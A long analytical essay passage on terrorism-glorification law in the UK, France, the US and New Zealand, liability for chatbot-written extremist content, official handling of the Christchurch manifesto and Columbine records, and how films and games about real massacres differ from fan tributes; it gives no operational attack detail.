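Movements that some call terrorist and others call liberation are harder cases, because their supporters may believe that the struggle continues. British law has no exemption for a just cause. In *R v F* (2007), the Court of Appeal rejected a Libyan refugee's argument that resistance to Muammar Gaddafi's dictatorship could not be terrorism. In *R v Gul* (2013), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had posted videos of insurgents attacking coalition troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, although the judges were uneasy about how broadly the law defined terrorism.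 One safeguard is that the Attorney General may have to consent to a prosecution connected with another country's affairs, as the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Terrorism and Protests* (2023) points out.

In the UK, a supporter's legal risk can depend more on whether the government has banned the group than on the merits of its cause. Inviting support for a banned group is an offence, even if the speaker doesn't glorify an attack. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Hall (2025) writes that protesters who chanted in support of Hamas could be prosecuted for this offence, but those who urged Yemen to "turn another ship around" could not, because the UK had never banned the Houthis. He attributes the absence of a ban partly to concern about interrupting humanitarian aid.

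A group can also be banned for praising an attack. The UK banned the Islamist group Hizb ut-Tahrir in January 2024 after parts of it celebrated the Hamas attacks of October 2023 and called the attackers heroes. Hall observes that a group could in theory be banned without knowing that its praise might encourage anyone, which is arguably too broad. The definition of terrorism also covers serious damage to property. Hall wrote that the 2025 ban on the protest group Palestine Action had exposed "real uncertainty" about that part of the definition, according to Internazionale's *UK watchdog says counterterrorism law could hit protests, free speech* (2026).

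These disputes are a reason for an AI model not to decide how to handle a request based only on the word "terrorist". A historian can argue that the African National Congress was right to take up arms against apartheid without suggesting that anyone should bomb anything now. The British emulation test accommodates that argument much better than the French test, whose wording does not distinguish between defending a past struggle and paying tribute to a recent killer.

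### A killer without a cause

In July 2024, a 17-year-old murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, England. The authorities did not classify the attack as terrorism, because British law requires that the attacker meant to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. In *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack*, Hall (2025) advised against widening the legal definition of terrorism and suggested that the government instead consider a new offence of planning a mass-casualty attack without a terrorist motive.

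Such an offence would cover planning but not praise. Someone who publicly called the Columbine gunmen heroes and urged readers to copy them would probably not commit the section 1 offence, since there is no act of terrorism to glorify. The ordinary law on encouraging murder would still apply, but it mostly requires more direct encouragement, so the birthday poem would be lawful.

Laws elsewhere differ on whether the attacker must have had an ideological motive. The EU directive counts certain violent crimes as terrorism if the attacker aimed to seriously intimidate a population. That doesn't require an ideology, but a school shooter who mainly wanted fame might not have had that aim. Australia's definition requires a political, religious or ideological cause, but its classification code also bars works that promote or incite violence of any kind. France again has the broadest prohibition.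 Its 1881 press law bans *apologie* of murder whatever the motive, so a French admirer who celebrated a school massacre could be prosecuted without prosecutors having to call the massacre terrorism.

American law protects even open admiration for a massacre. The strangers who urged the Evergreen attacker to be a "hero" came closer to a crime, because they were encouraging a particular boy. A prosecutor would still have to prove that they seriously wanted him to attack.

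### Who is liable for what a chatbot writes

Hall raised the problem of chatbots in January 2024, after testing several. "Only human beings can commit terrorism offences," he wrote, as quoted in LBC's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots* (2024). In the following year's annual report, he examined who might be liable at each stage.

The simplest case is a user who asks a model for terrorist propaganda and publishes it. He has seen the text before posting it, so he is as liable as if he had written it. The same applies to someone who makes and shares a deepfake of the Christchurch attacker calling for more attacks. The use of AI does not affect whether the content is criminal in either case. Hall emphasises that most propaganda is lawful because it encourages sympathy rather than attacks.

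If the user keeps the conversation to himself, the publication offences don't apply, however extreme his prompts, because no other person receives anything. He could still commit a crime by preparing an attack or collecting instructions for one. If a chatbot replies to many people on a social network, its replies might count as published, but a prosecutor would also have to show that the person prompting it could predict what it would say.

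The developer that trained a model does not appear to be the publisher of what the model later generates. A separate offence covers distributing terrorist publications, including by providing a service, but Hall reads it as covering access to publications that already exist. Someone who supplied a model directly to a user, intending to help the user commit a publication offence, could be liable under the Serious Crime Act 2007. Believing that the user would encourage terrorism with it is not enough, because Parliament excluded the encouragement and distribution offences from the Act's provisions based on belief.

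Hall considered a new offence of making or supplying a chatbot designed to produce terrorist content. He had found no chatbot built to radicalise people, but thought a law might be a useful signal to technology companies. He found it difficult to draft. An offence based on what the maker expected could catch a satirist, or the developer of a general model who is virtually certain that a few of its many users will misuse it. An offence limited to chatbots built specifically for terrorist purposes would avoid this, but that purpose would be very hard to prove. He therefore preferred an offence covering programs specifically designed to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion or sexuality. This would cover a bot built to promote the Christchurch attacker's ideas, but not one that imitates a Columbine gunman for his fans.

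The Home Office's *The Government Response to the Annual Report* (2025) acknowledged "practical challenges" in applying terrorism law to AI developers and said the department was considering legislation. In March 2026 the government proposed a power to amend the Online Safety Act by regulation to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Round 2* (2026) says the power seems intended to place duties on chatbot providers, and warns that Parliament would have little chance to scrutinise the resulting rules. The power is limited to illegal content and the use of AI for certain serious offences, so it would not cover most fan tributes to school shooters.

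American courts have barely begun to consider whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was protected speech. If other courts agree, an AI company might not be able to rely on *Brandenburg* to defend words that would be protected if a person had written them.

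## Historical analysis and the attacker's own words

A student who asks how the Columbine gunmen planned their attack needs some of what they wrote, because much of the evidence is in their diaries. Fans read the same diaries and may even quote the same line as a historian, so the historian's work differs from theirs in how it uses the line.

A historian tests a killer's claims. If a gunman wrote that he wanted revenge on bullies, she can compare this with his plan. Bombs that would have killed anyone nearby don't fit a grudge against a few athletes. She also follows the consequences of the attack, so a history of Columbine can describe the 26 years that Anne Marie Hochhalter lived with her injuries, which a birthday poem for one of the gunmen would almost certainly leave out.

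Historians also test official accounts. After Columbine, victims' families went to court to make the sheriff's office publish its final report, then persuaded a judge to release video footage, police calls and other evidence. The Denver weekly Westword reported that this evidence contradicted the official account on several key points.

### Explaining a motive without excusing it

People who explain why someone committed a massacre risk being accused of excusing it. Explaining a massacre means giving its causes or the killer's reasons for it. Justifying it means claiming that it was right. Excusing it means accepting that it was wrong but claiming that the killer deserves less blame, perhaps because he was delusional.

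The "because" in "He attacked because his classmates humiliated him" might introduce the reason he gave, what the writer thinks caused the attack, or some justification for it. A writer who means one of the first two can easily seem to mean the third.

An explanation of an attack excuses the attacker only if a further premise is true, such as that humiliation left him unable to choose anything else. That is usually implausible, since many humiliated teenagers hurt nobody. A historian can therefore accept that humiliation contributed to an attack and still blame the attacker fully. Sometimes, though, such a premise is true. If a killer was psychotic, his illness may reduce his blame, and a historian who left it out to avoid seeming lenient would mislead her readers.

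Meta confused explanation with approval when its internal guidance classed a claim about the causes of the September 11 attacks as glorification. But some accounts do excuse a killer, even without saying so. The sentence "After years of torment, he finally struck back" presents the killer's grievance as fact and the murders as a response to it. A more careful writer might say that he described himself as bullied, that people who knew him disagree about how isolated he was, and that he tried to kill students he had never met. The reader still learns about the claim of bullying, but also who made it and what counts against it.

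Murtaza Hussain, a journalist at The Intercept, did something similar with the Christchurch attacker's manifesto. RNZ's *Manifesto ban divides media* (2019) describes how he read it closely despite his initial reluctance. He explained the attacker's belief that people of colour in Western countries are away from their true homes, then objected that people have no real home except where they live or grew up. He concluded that the attacker's demands could only be genocidal. He was most disturbed to hear politer versions of the same ideas from politicians and in the news. He could hardly have recognised them if he had dismissed the manifesto as madness.

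### New Zealand's ban on the Christchurch manifesto and video

Hussain could read the manifesto legally in the United States. New Zealand's Classification Office banned it eight days after the attack, having already banned the attacker's livestream. The office classified both as "objectionable", meaning their availability is likely to harm the public good. Possessing the manifesto carries a maximum sentence of 10 years in prison, and sharing it carries 14, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2019), which opposed the ban.

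New Zealand's Court of Appeal ruled in an earlier case that describing or depicting a prohibited activity does not necessarily promote it. The way the material treats the activity must have the effect of promoting or supporting it, whatever the maker intended. This distinction is close to the one between depiction and glorification.

The attacker filmed the almost 17-minute video with a camera apparently fixed to his helmet. One man asked the Film and Literature Board of Review to lift the ban, arguing among other things that television news shows worse violence. The board upheld the ban in June 2019 because the video celebrated the murders as well as showing them. It pointed to the music the attacker played on the way to the attack, the references on his weapons, his laughter, and his regret that he had not killed more people.

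Some of the reasons in the Classification Office's *Christchurch Mosque Attack Livestream classification decision* (2019) apply to the footage whoever posts it, even if they aren't celebrating the attack. The attacker comments on how his weapons performed, which could help someone planning another attack. The victims are easy to identify, so relatives could watch them die, and survivors would know that strangers were watching what had happened to them. The office later issued an interim ban on a film that reused the footage to claim that the attacks never happened (*Acting Chief Censor bans video featuring the March 15 Mosque attacks*).

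The manifesto has no footage, so the office needed a different argument for banning it. The Classification Office's *Notice of Decision Under Section 38(1)* bases the ban on the attacker's calls for immediate violence, his justifications for murdering children, the possible targets he identified in New Zealand and his brief references to explosives. The office also thought that continued sharing would make him an example to others who wanted notoriety. The notice says the ban was not a response to his racism or extreme political views.

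It said most adults would probably find the manifesto unpersuasive, but a few vulnerable readers might act on it. It also warned that the attacker had filled the text with jokes and references that his intended readers would recognise but others would misunderstand. For example, a newspaper might treat a sarcastic remark about video games as a confession. An ordinary reader looking for the causes of the attack would therefore probably need help interpreting the text.

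### Who got access

The office accepted that the manifesto could be valuable to researchers and reporters, and allowed them to apply for exemptions for NZ$102.20 each. The Classification Office's *Official Information Act request* (2022) lists all 63 exemptions that the office granted between January 2017 and early February 2022. It declined only two applications. Forty-seven of the exemptions covered the Christchurch manifesto, and 10 of those also covered the video. More than half of the 47 were for academic research. Others went to newsrooms, documentary-makers, authors, lawyers and a blogger.

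A typical exemption for the manifesto lasted a year. The holder might have to keep the file on a password-protected USB stick in a locked drawer, show it to nobody else and delete it when the exemption expired. One newsroom's file name for the video had to include an instruction to staff not to use it.

Few people who applied were turned away, but the figures can't show how many were put off by the fee or the paperwork. Graeme Edgeler, a public law specialist, objected in RNZ's *Legal experts say censorship on gunman's manifesto went too far* that reporters on tight deadlines could not wait for an exemption. The figures lend him some support, since the first exemptions for media reporting came on 3 April, 11 days after the ban.

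Edgeler wanted a restricted classification that would let certain groups read the manifesto without applying. The office had considered this but decided it would create uncertainty and be inconsistent with how it treated similar terrorist propaganda. The second reason is a good one. According to RNZ, the office had banned 41 terrorist publications before Christchurch, all from Islamic State or al-Qaeda, without protests from free-speech campaigners or the media. Easier access to a white supremacist's manifesto would have been hard to defend to New Zealand's Muslims.

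In *Censor right, but for the wrong reasons*, the media lawyer Steven Price (2019) thought the office had no choice, because New Zealand law automatically bans anything that promotes extreme violence, with no option of a restricted classification. The office had decided that this rule didn't apply, partly because the manifesto contains no detailed descriptions of violence. Price, who had not read it, replied that urging people to commit mass murder surely promotes extreme violence. He added that if he was wrong about the law, he would probably agree with Edgeler that the ban was too broad.

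### Whether a ban prevents understanding

The Free Speech Coalition, a campaign group, objected to the ban itself. Its spokesperson Stephen Franks argued that citizens should be able to read and reject evil ideas for themselves, as they can with Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, according to the New Zealand Law Society's *Disagreement with Censor's ban on terrorist's document*. The Chief Censor, David Shanks, replied in RNZ's *Chief censor defends classifying manifesto objectionable* that people shouldn't look to such publications for the reasons behind an attack, because their authors write them to incite others.

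Shanks was right that an attacker's account of himself is unreliable, but historians use unreliable sources all the time. The better defence of the ban is that people could still discuss the attacker's motives. The Christchurch newspaper The Press pointed out that the debate had been going on since the afternoon of the attack. In *Muir and Television New Zealand Ltd* (August 2019), the Broadcasting Standards Authority rejected a complaint about a television interview in which a religious studies scholar discussed possible motives. Still, the ban left most New Zealanders dependent on other people's accounts of the manifesto, with no lawful way to check them.

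The comparison with *Mein Kampf* came up again when the Classification Office examined the manifesto of the man who carried out the 2011 attacks in Norway. Its *Notice of Decision under Section 38(1)* (2021) calls *Mein Kampf* a significant historical document and says the manifesto is not one. This distinction is weak because a manifesto can become historically important by influencing later attackers, as this one did. A stronger argument for treating the two differently is that roughly half of the manifesto concerns a violent revolution and includes extensive practical advice, which a Royal Commission found the Christchurch attacker had followed to a significant degree.

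The office had taken no action on the Norwegian manifesto for a decade, partly to avoid drawing attention to it. Announcing a ban advertises the document, but a secret ban could make people criminals without their knowledge. The office calls this the "classification paradox". When it consulted religious groups, academics, young people and others, some warned that a ban could make the text more desirable. One participant replied that hatred is easier to spread than to challenge.

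Bans in one country also have limited reach. The Buffalo attacker copied large parts of the Christchurch manifesto into his own.

### What Colorado released, withheld and destroyed

American officials handled the Columbine gunmen's writings very differently. In 2001, Westword and then the Rocky Mountain News published long extracts from one gunman's journal, and the Denver Post sued for the rest of the material that police had taken from the gunmen's homes, according to Westword. The case took five years. Fox News' *Court Columbine diaries to stay private for now* reported that Colorado's Supreme Court ruled the material a public record but let the sheriff decide whether releasing it was in the public interest, a decision that could be challenged in court.

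In July 2006, Sheriff Ted Mink released 946 pages of Columbine records. About 25,000 pages were already public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Last Batch of Columbine Massacre Notes Released*. Journal entries containing bomb-making instructions stayed private, CBS News reported. Mink also withheld the "basement tapes", home recordings in which the gunmen showed off their weapons and discussed their plan, because he thought they could inspire copycats.

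The gunmen's parents had opposed any release for the same reason, but many victims' families had wanted the tapes made public, according to Westword's *Split Decision*.

The released pages included hit lists, maps and lists of supplies, along with declarations of unrequited love, according to Campus Safety's *Columbine Killers’ Private Documents Released* (2006). Historians can use the plans to show that the gunmen did not suddenly snap. Fans value the diaries for other reasons, and a declaration of love can help someone portray a killer as a sensitive boyfriend even though it contains nothing dangerous in itself. Withholding bomb instructions could make an attack harder to copy, but it couldn't stop readers from becoming fond of the gunmen.

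Mink later approved the destruction of the tapes. The sheriff's office confirmed that every known copy was destroyed in 2011, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Columbine killers’ “basement tapes” destroyed in 2011, records request reveals*. Historians now have to rely on the written accounts of some journalists who saw the tapes in December 1999, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported. Destroying the tapes stopped fans from turning them into edits. New Zealand's practice of keeping copies locked away risks a leak, but it lets researchers check whether earlier accounts were accurate.

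### Exemptions based on purpose

Meta's policy bans material made by the perpetrator of a designated attack and lists no exception for research. It also treats directly quoting a designated person or group as support unless the caption condemns them, discusses them neutrally or reports news. A historian who posts one sentence from a manifesto with a critical caption seems to satisfy the quotation rule. It is unclear whether she breaks the ban on perpetrators' material, because the policy doesn't specify whether a single sentence counts.

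The European Union's 2021 regulation on terrorist content online depends more on why someone publishes the material. It lets national authorities order a platform to remove terrorist content within an hour, but it exempts material that people publish for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes, or to prevent or counter terrorism. Officials have to assess the true purpose, so an admirer can't protect a reposted manifesto by labelling it "research".

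An AI model would struggle to apply either this exemption or New Zealand's, because it usually can't verify that a user is a researcher and can't make the user keep its answer secure. But most students don't need the full manifesto. A model can explain what the attacker believed, where he got his ideas and what is wrong with them, and that explanation would be safe to give to almost anyone.

### Quoting, summarising, translating and imitating

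A quotation can show exactly what an attacker said. In its public decision on the Christchurch manifesto, the New Zealand office quotes several passages, including the attacker's justifications for killing children, and explains how each is meant to affect the reader. One short passage is enough to prove that he defended murdering children, and ten pages would add little but more of his propaganda. Shanks warned that quoting the manifesto might be lawful but still required care, because the attacker had counted on media coverage to spread his message.

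A faithful summary of a manifesto could spread the attacker's ideas better than the original, even though it seems safer because it leaves out his words. The office described the Christchurch manifesto as lengthy, amateurish and somewhat contradictory, and the Norwegian one as bloated and dense. Few people will finish either. A model asked for the main argument in 300 words could remove the repetition and contradictions and make a clearer case for mass murder than the attacker did.

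Such a summary would lose the jokes that appeal to insiders, and perhaps some of the authority that sympathisers give to a killer's own words, but it could still reach people who would never have opened the manifesto. An analytical summary avoids this by keeping the contradictions, identifying borrowed ideas and saying which claims are false. The model should do this without being asked, because a student who requests "a summary" may not think to request criticism.

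A full translation of a manifesto keeps nearly everything in it, including threats and instructions, and makes it readable to a new audience. Scholars need translations, especially when they study attacks outside their own country, but a translated passage with commentary will often be enough. A user who pastes in a whole manifesto and asks for a fluent translation is asking the model to help distribute it, whatever his purpose.

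Imitation is the hardest to defend as analysis. A newly written manifesto in the Christchurch attacker's style is not evidence of what he thought, and it contains no claims about him that a historian could check. It might demonstrate his techniques, but a teacher could do that more clearly with a short annotated passage from the original. A researcher might have a legitimate use for invented manifestos in training software to detect real ones, but this requires controls on who receives the texts, which an ordinary chatbot conversation doesn't provide. An attacker who, like the Buffalo attacker, didn't want to write his own manifesto could also use a convincing imitation.

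### Which details an analysis needs

The same subject can contain details that help a historian and others that help mainly an imitator.

| Subject | What analysis needs | What serves an imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | How long it took, who noticed and which warnings people missed | Checklists and ways to avoid notice |
| Weapons | What the attacker used, how he got it and whether it worked | Designs, quantities and corrections to what failed |
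| Targets | Whom he wanted to kill and why | Other places he considered and their weaknesses |
| Ideas | His main claims, their origins and the evidence against them | Slogans and calls to action without comment |
| Self-image | How he wanted people to see him | His posed photographs and a guide to his outfit |

Police officers and bomb specialists may need details from the last column, but they have other ways to get them. New Zealand's law, for example, lets the police and courts hold the Christchurch video. The student writing about Columbine needs to know that the gunmen's bombs failed, because this changes what kind of attack it was, but she doesn't need to know how to make them work.

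Details about an attacker's self-image are less dangerous but easier to include by accident. The Norwegian attacker ended his manifesto with flattering, retouched photographs of himself, which he hoped the media would use. A historian can describe the photographs as evidence of his vanity, but printing one at the top of a chapter would give him the publicity he wanted.

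## Novels, films and games about real attacks

A novelist or director who interrupts a scene to say that a killer's account of himself is false, as a historian can, will usually ruin the scene. Some of the most respected works about real attacks never condemn the attacker. Admirers of the same killers also write stories and build games about them. To tell admirers' works from the others, people tend to look at whose viewpoint a work takes, whether the victims appear, what follows the killing, whether killing is rewarded, and the work's overall attitude. All of these tests have exceptions, which are easiest to see in works that survivors and critics have argued about in public.

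### *Elephant* and the missing explanation

Gus Van Sant's *Elephant* won the top prize at Cannes in 2003. Van Sant had planned a television film about Columbine. Vith's *Remaking Columbine* recounts that the president of HBO Films ruled this out and suggested following the approach of an earlier *Elephant*, a 1989 British film about killings in Northern Ireland. Van Sant set his film at a school in Portland, Oregon, and made up the characters, but kept much of the Columbine plan, including the bombs, which fail to explode.

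For most of the film, the camera follows students along corridors in long, unbroken shots while they take photographs, gossip and eat lunch. The gunshots are quieter than in an action film. For about two seconds, viewers look along the barrel of a gun at students running away. Van Sant shows one gunman playing a violent video game and classmates bullying the other, but he presents neither as the cause. Near the end, one gunman shoots his partner in mid-sentence. The film stops while he is deciding which of two hiding students to kill first, without showing a funeral or an investigation.

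Van Sant told The List (2004) that he didn't want to explain anything, because one explanation rules out several others. "This film is not a sermon," he said in another interview, which Vith quotes.

Critics disagreed sharply about the film. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2003) compared it to the Vietnam Veterans Memorial in Washington and said it produced a deep sense of grief. Vineberg (2003), in *Cold-blooded*, admired its craft but called it an art-house version of an exploitation picture. Willamette Week's *Van Sant's Vision* reports that Variety's lead critic found it "gross and exploitative", and calls the lack of any explanation the most disturbing thing about it. These critics broadly agree about what the film shows but disagree about whether Van Sant's silence respects the dead or avoids a duty to them.

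Van Sant's silence kept *Elephant* from spreading the myth that bullies drove the Columbine gunmen to kill, an advantage that was harder to see in 2003. Blaming the bullies would have flattered the gunmen even in a film that condemned them. Van Sant also avoided giving the gunmen what they seem to have wanted. In recordings made before the attack, they discussed which director might film their story and how he should tell it. Vith thinks *Elephant* is probably not the film they had in mind.

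### Two films about Norway and one about Tasmania

Two 2018 films about the 2011 attacks in Norway treat the attacker in nearly opposite ways. In *Utøya: July 22*, the Norwegian director Erik Poppe follows Kaja, a fictional teenager looking for her sister on the island where the attacker murdered 69 people. After a short opening about the bombing in Oslo, the rest of the film is a single shot that lasts about as long as the real shooting did. Viewers see the attacker only from a distance and hear his gunfire. Poppe consulted survivors and said he wanted to shift attention from the killer back to the young people on the island. Some Norwegians thought the film came too soon, and some critics objected to filming a massacre as a thriller.

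In *22 July*, the British director Paul Greengrass shows the attacker's face, includes his lawyer as a character and gives him a good deal to say. The attacks take up roughly the first half hour. The rest follows the trial and the recovery of Viljar Hanssen, a real survivor who testifies in front of the man who shot him. Greengrass said he was interested in how Norway's democracy had responded. Critics who thought he still spent too much time on the killer had a point, but viewers can't see a court defeat the attacker's ideas without hearing some of them. Poppe's film has the opposite limitation, because Kaja doesn't know who is shooting or why.

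Justin Kurzel's *Nitram* (2021) is about the man who murdered 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in 1996. Kurzel stays with the killer for almost all of the film but never uses his name, although the title is his first name spelled backwards. He portrays the killer as lonely and frightening, and the killer's parents as exhausted. In one scene, a shop sells the killer guns without asking for a licence. Kurzel cuts away just before the shooting starts and ends with text about Australia's gun laws. He and the writer, Shaun Grant, presented the film as an argument about guns. Many Tasmanians, including some survivors of the attack, did not want it made.

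Of these three films, *Nitram* would probably worry an AI company most if a user described it in a request. It portrays a lonely misfit sympathetically and contains almost nothing about the people he murdered, and fans of killers prefer those they can relate to. But the film never presents the massacre as an achievement. The gun shop scene is alarming because viewers know what the customer will do, so they think about the people he is going to kill, even though none of them appears in the scene.

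### A role-playing game about Columbine

In *Super Columbine Massacre RPG!* (2005), the player controls the two Columbine gunmen. Danny Ledonne, an amateur designer from Colorado, released the game anonymously and for free on the sixth anniversary of the attack. It looks like a children's role-playing game from the 1990s, with small cartoon figures seen from above. The player plants the bombs, which fail, and then walks the gunmen through the school. Meeting a student or teacher can start a battle that the player can't leave without killing or dying, but the player decides how many people to kill. Ledonne gave the victims labels such as "Jock Type" instead of real names.

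After the gunmen kill themselves, the player sees photographs of their bodies, of students comforting one another and of the gunmen as children. The second half takes place in hell, where the gunmen fight monsters from a video game they loved. Then, at a press conference at the school, people blame music and video games.

In *Playing Columbine*, Jenkins (2008) interviewed Ledonne about why he made the game. Ledonne had been at another Colorado high school in 1999. He had listened to the same music and played the same games as the gunmen, and at times had felt similar anger or depression. He wanted to answer the politicians and commentators who had blamed popular culture. Part of his answer is subtle. When a gunman drinks from a water fountain, the game displays the official analysis of Denver's water. Some players thought this meant nothing, and others took it to mean that whatever caused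 the massacre, it wasn't something in the water.

About 10,000 people downloaded the game in its first year. Newspapers discovered it in the spring of 2006, and by 2008 Ledonne counted nearly 700,000 downloads from the main site alone. A friend of Rachel Scott, one of the murdered students, complained that players could kill her over and over. A victim's father said it disgusted him. One survivor who played it thought it glamorised the gunmen but was partly glad it existed, because it might start a conversation about the attack. Two young reporters who had grown up with school shooting drills felt sick while preparing their YR Media story, *Could A Game Based On Columbine Promote Anti-Violence?*.

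In September 2006, a gunman killed one student and injured 19 other people at Dawson College in Montreal. The gunman had reportedly mentioned the game online, and Ledonne received threats for days. Joel Kornek, who survived the shooting, also wrote angrily to Ledonne after leaving hospital. The two men later worked together, and Ledonne says their collaboration led to his documentary about the game and Kornek's suicide-prevention website.

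A few months later, the Slamdance film festival chose the game as a finalist in its independent games competition, then withdrew it. The festival's organiser cited the feelings of the victims' families, among other reasons. The makers of half of the 14 finalists pulled out in protest, although one game was later reinstated. Jonathan Blow, one of the protesters, thought Ledonne's game lacked compassion but clearly belonged at the festival.

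### Roblox recreations of real attacks

Roblox is a gaming platform, popular with children, where users build games for one another. Some users have recreated massacres. An ADL researcher easily found versions of the Christchurch attack there, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2022). ADL has since identified more than 40 games, on Roblox and elsewhere, that recreate real attacks. Members of the True Crime Community make many of them, share the files in private channels when Roblox bans a game, and post recordings of themselves playing.

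ADL's *The Dark Side of Roblox* describes the best-documented maker of such games, a group of Roblox developers. In the group's version of Columbine, two players are dressed as the gunmen. In its version of the 2022 attack on an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas, the children hide under desks or play dead when the shooting starts. Players can dismember their victims. They try to survive until the police arrive, and then must either die fighting or kill themselves. The group's Roblox page also appeared to sell avatar clothing with the Columbine game's artwork on it.

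The Star's *Roblox user group re-creates real-life mass shooting events* (2025) reported that the group attracted hundreds of fans. Bloomberg's reporters saw more than 60 people playing in one Columbine recreation, according to Aletihad. Roblox said it shut the group down after ADL contacted the company. But recreations kept appearing. MPR News (2026) reported in June that the parents of a victim of the Annunciation attack in Minneapolis had demanded that Roblox remove every school shooting simulation and explain how it would keep them off the platform. Roblox did not tell reporters whether it would answer the parents.

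### Why one game had defenders and the others did not

Both the 2005 game and the Roblox recreations let a player act as a real murderer in a copy of the place he attacked. Artists and critics defended Ledonne, who made the 2005 game, but hardly anyone has defended the Roblox developers.

Part of the difference is who controlled the servers. Slamdance removed Ledonne's game too, but he had his own website and supporters who hosted copies, so no company could take it away from the public. The Roblox developers depended on a company whose rules forbid content that glorifies mass violence and whose customers include young children. Roblox could also reasonably remove Ledonne's game without deciding whether it was art.

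That doesn't explain why people who defended one would be embarrassed to defend the other. The obvious explanation is that Ledonne meant well. His stated intentions are weak evidence of that, since the leaders of the Roblox group also deny glorifying violence and have tried to distance themselves from the True Crime Community. Better evidence is that he set up a discussion forum and replied to people who were angry with him. By contrast, the maker of a 2007 game about the Virginia Tech attack released it less than a month after the murders, and offered to take it down and apologise if people donated enough money. Ledonne compared the offer to a hostage note.

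Even good evidence of a creator's intention has limits, because it lies outside the work. Ledonne published an artist's statement only after someone had exposed his identity. The statement didn't change the game, and someone who downloaded it in 2005 knew nothing about the man who made it.

ADL seems to give more weight to the audience. It argues that the Roblox games glorify violence whatever their makers claim, and it points to how fans and players receive them. Their reactions are a good reason for concern about the games' effects, but they don't determine whether a work is a tribute. Some of the 700,000 downloads of Ledonne's game surely came from admirers of the gunmen. If admirers could turn a work into a tribute by enjoying it, any film about Columbine would risk becoming one.

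The games' contents explain more than their audiences do. A version of Ledonne's game that stopped when the gunmen died, without the photographs of grieving students or the press conference, would be much closer to a Roblox recreation. In *Super Columbine Massacre RPG* (2006), the Spanish art centre LABoral presents Ledonne's game as a work by a named artist. A curator could exhibit a Roblox recreation there too, and visitors might learn something about the fandom, but going by ADL's descriptions, they would find little in the recreation except the shooting.

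So the difference is mostly in the framing, by which I mean what the maker put into the work, not a disclaimer attached to it. Ledonne's framing was only partly successful. Some sympathetic reviewers thought the cartoon style and the long section set in hell obscured what he wanted to say.

### Exceptions to the tests

Viewpoint is the easiest test to apply and probably the least reliable. Martin Amis's 2006 short story about the last days of one of the September 11 hijackers stays close to the man's thoughts, but it makes him constipated, nauseous and joyless, so an admirer would find little in it to love. A tribute can be told by a girl who adores the killer, without ever entering his mind. The boyfriend story in the third Columbine request (C) would probably work this way.

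Whether the victims have anything to do besides die is a more useful test than whether they appear at all. The students in *Elephant* have hobbies, diets and bad parents, and a viewer spends about an hour with them before anyone fires a gun. IBTimes UK's *Virtual Recreation of Sandy Hook Elementary School Shooting Found on Roblox* reports that a game about the attack gave its characters the names of real victims. The names made the game crueller. Kurzel left out the people murdered at Port Arthur, which spared their relatives a re-enactment.

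What happens to the attacker can also be a misleading sign of whether a work glorifies him. *Elephant* shows almost no consequences, while the Roblox group's games always end in the gunman's death. That ending does little to deter a player who admires killers, because many of the attackers whom fans admire killed themselves, and dying is part of the story they admire. The consequences for everyone else are better evidence. Greengrass devotes much of *22 July* to a teenager learning to walk again, which a tribute to the man who shot him would be unlikely to include.

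Rewards for killing seem like clearer evidence of celebration, but their meaning depends on what players know and which role they play. One Roblox game about Christchurch plays audio from the attacker's livestream and sets the player a number of Muslims to kill, and it is hard to imagine an innocent reading. Ledonne's game also displays a message after each battle, congratulating the player on a victory for the Trench Coat Mafia. Players who know that the gunmen never belonged to that group can see that Ledonne is mocking the press, while other players see only praise for winning. In *Ready or Not*, a 2023 game about a police unit, one mission takes place during a school shooting, and the player succeeds by stopping it.

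A writer can reward a killer through the story, even without a scoring system or any words of approval. For example, a timid boy might become calm and powerful when he picks up a gun, or a girl who ignored him might finally understand him after he dies.

The stance of the whole work is the best test, because it takes in all these details together. It would correctly separate *Nitram* from a fan film, and Ledonne's game from the Christchurch one. Its weakness is that people don't always watch the whole work. On 4 March 2005, a teenager in Minnesota took *Elephant* to a friend's house and skipped to the scenes in which the students plan and carry out their attack. The Washington Times (2005) carried the account of the friend, who said that the boys talked about the film afterwards and that it all seemed normal. Later that month, the teenager shot dead five fellow students at Red Lake High School.

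He may have chosen the film because he was already planning an attack, so this doesn't show that it gave him the idea. But he skipped nearly everything that made *Elephant* a serious film, including the slow hour in which viewers get to know the students. In 2019, two attackers at a school in Suzano, Brazil, wore clothes that resembled those of Van Sant's gunmen, although one admiring critic had doubted in 2003 that the film would ever inspire anyone to copy it.

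Fans who make edits do something similar to what the Red Lake attacker did. ADL reports that their collages mix pictures of real killers with images from films about fictional shootings. Ben Coccio's *Zero Day* (2003) would be especially useful to them, because Coccio set out to recreate the Columbine gunmen's video diaries and the sheriff's office has destroyed the originals. An edit made from such a film can be a tribute even though the film is not, and the person who cut out the rest of the film is responsible for that tribute.

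### The case for artistic freedom

If a company let its model write about a real killer only when the work visibly condemned him, the rule would be simple, but it would produce a lot of bad fiction. Murderers would call themselves wicked, or narrators would keep interrupting to condemn them. Most readers already know that massacres are wrong, so repeating it would teach them nothing. They might learn more from a man who thinks well of himself while he prepares to do something monstrous, and a writer can't portray him accurately without showing his good opinion of himself.

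The rule wouldn't even keep out the works it was meant for. A Roblox developer could satisfy it by adding a final screen that says murder is wrong, and a lurid film could do so by ending with a moral. *Elephant* would fail because it doesn't state one.

Writers can also reach people whom condemnation doesn't. Ledonne said that learning more about the Columbine gunmen was like looking in a mirror, and that he did not want to end up like them. He saw a therapist and took up martial arts. He had been reading about real people, but a novel could plausibly give an angry teenager the same shock. It could do so only if he recognised himself in the killer, and he would have no reason to if the killer were written as a monster.

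Ledonne told Jenkins that the press accepted films, books and articles about Columbine but objected to the very existence of a game. Few of these critics discussed how he had designed it. He compares games like his to newspaper editorials, because both make an argument.

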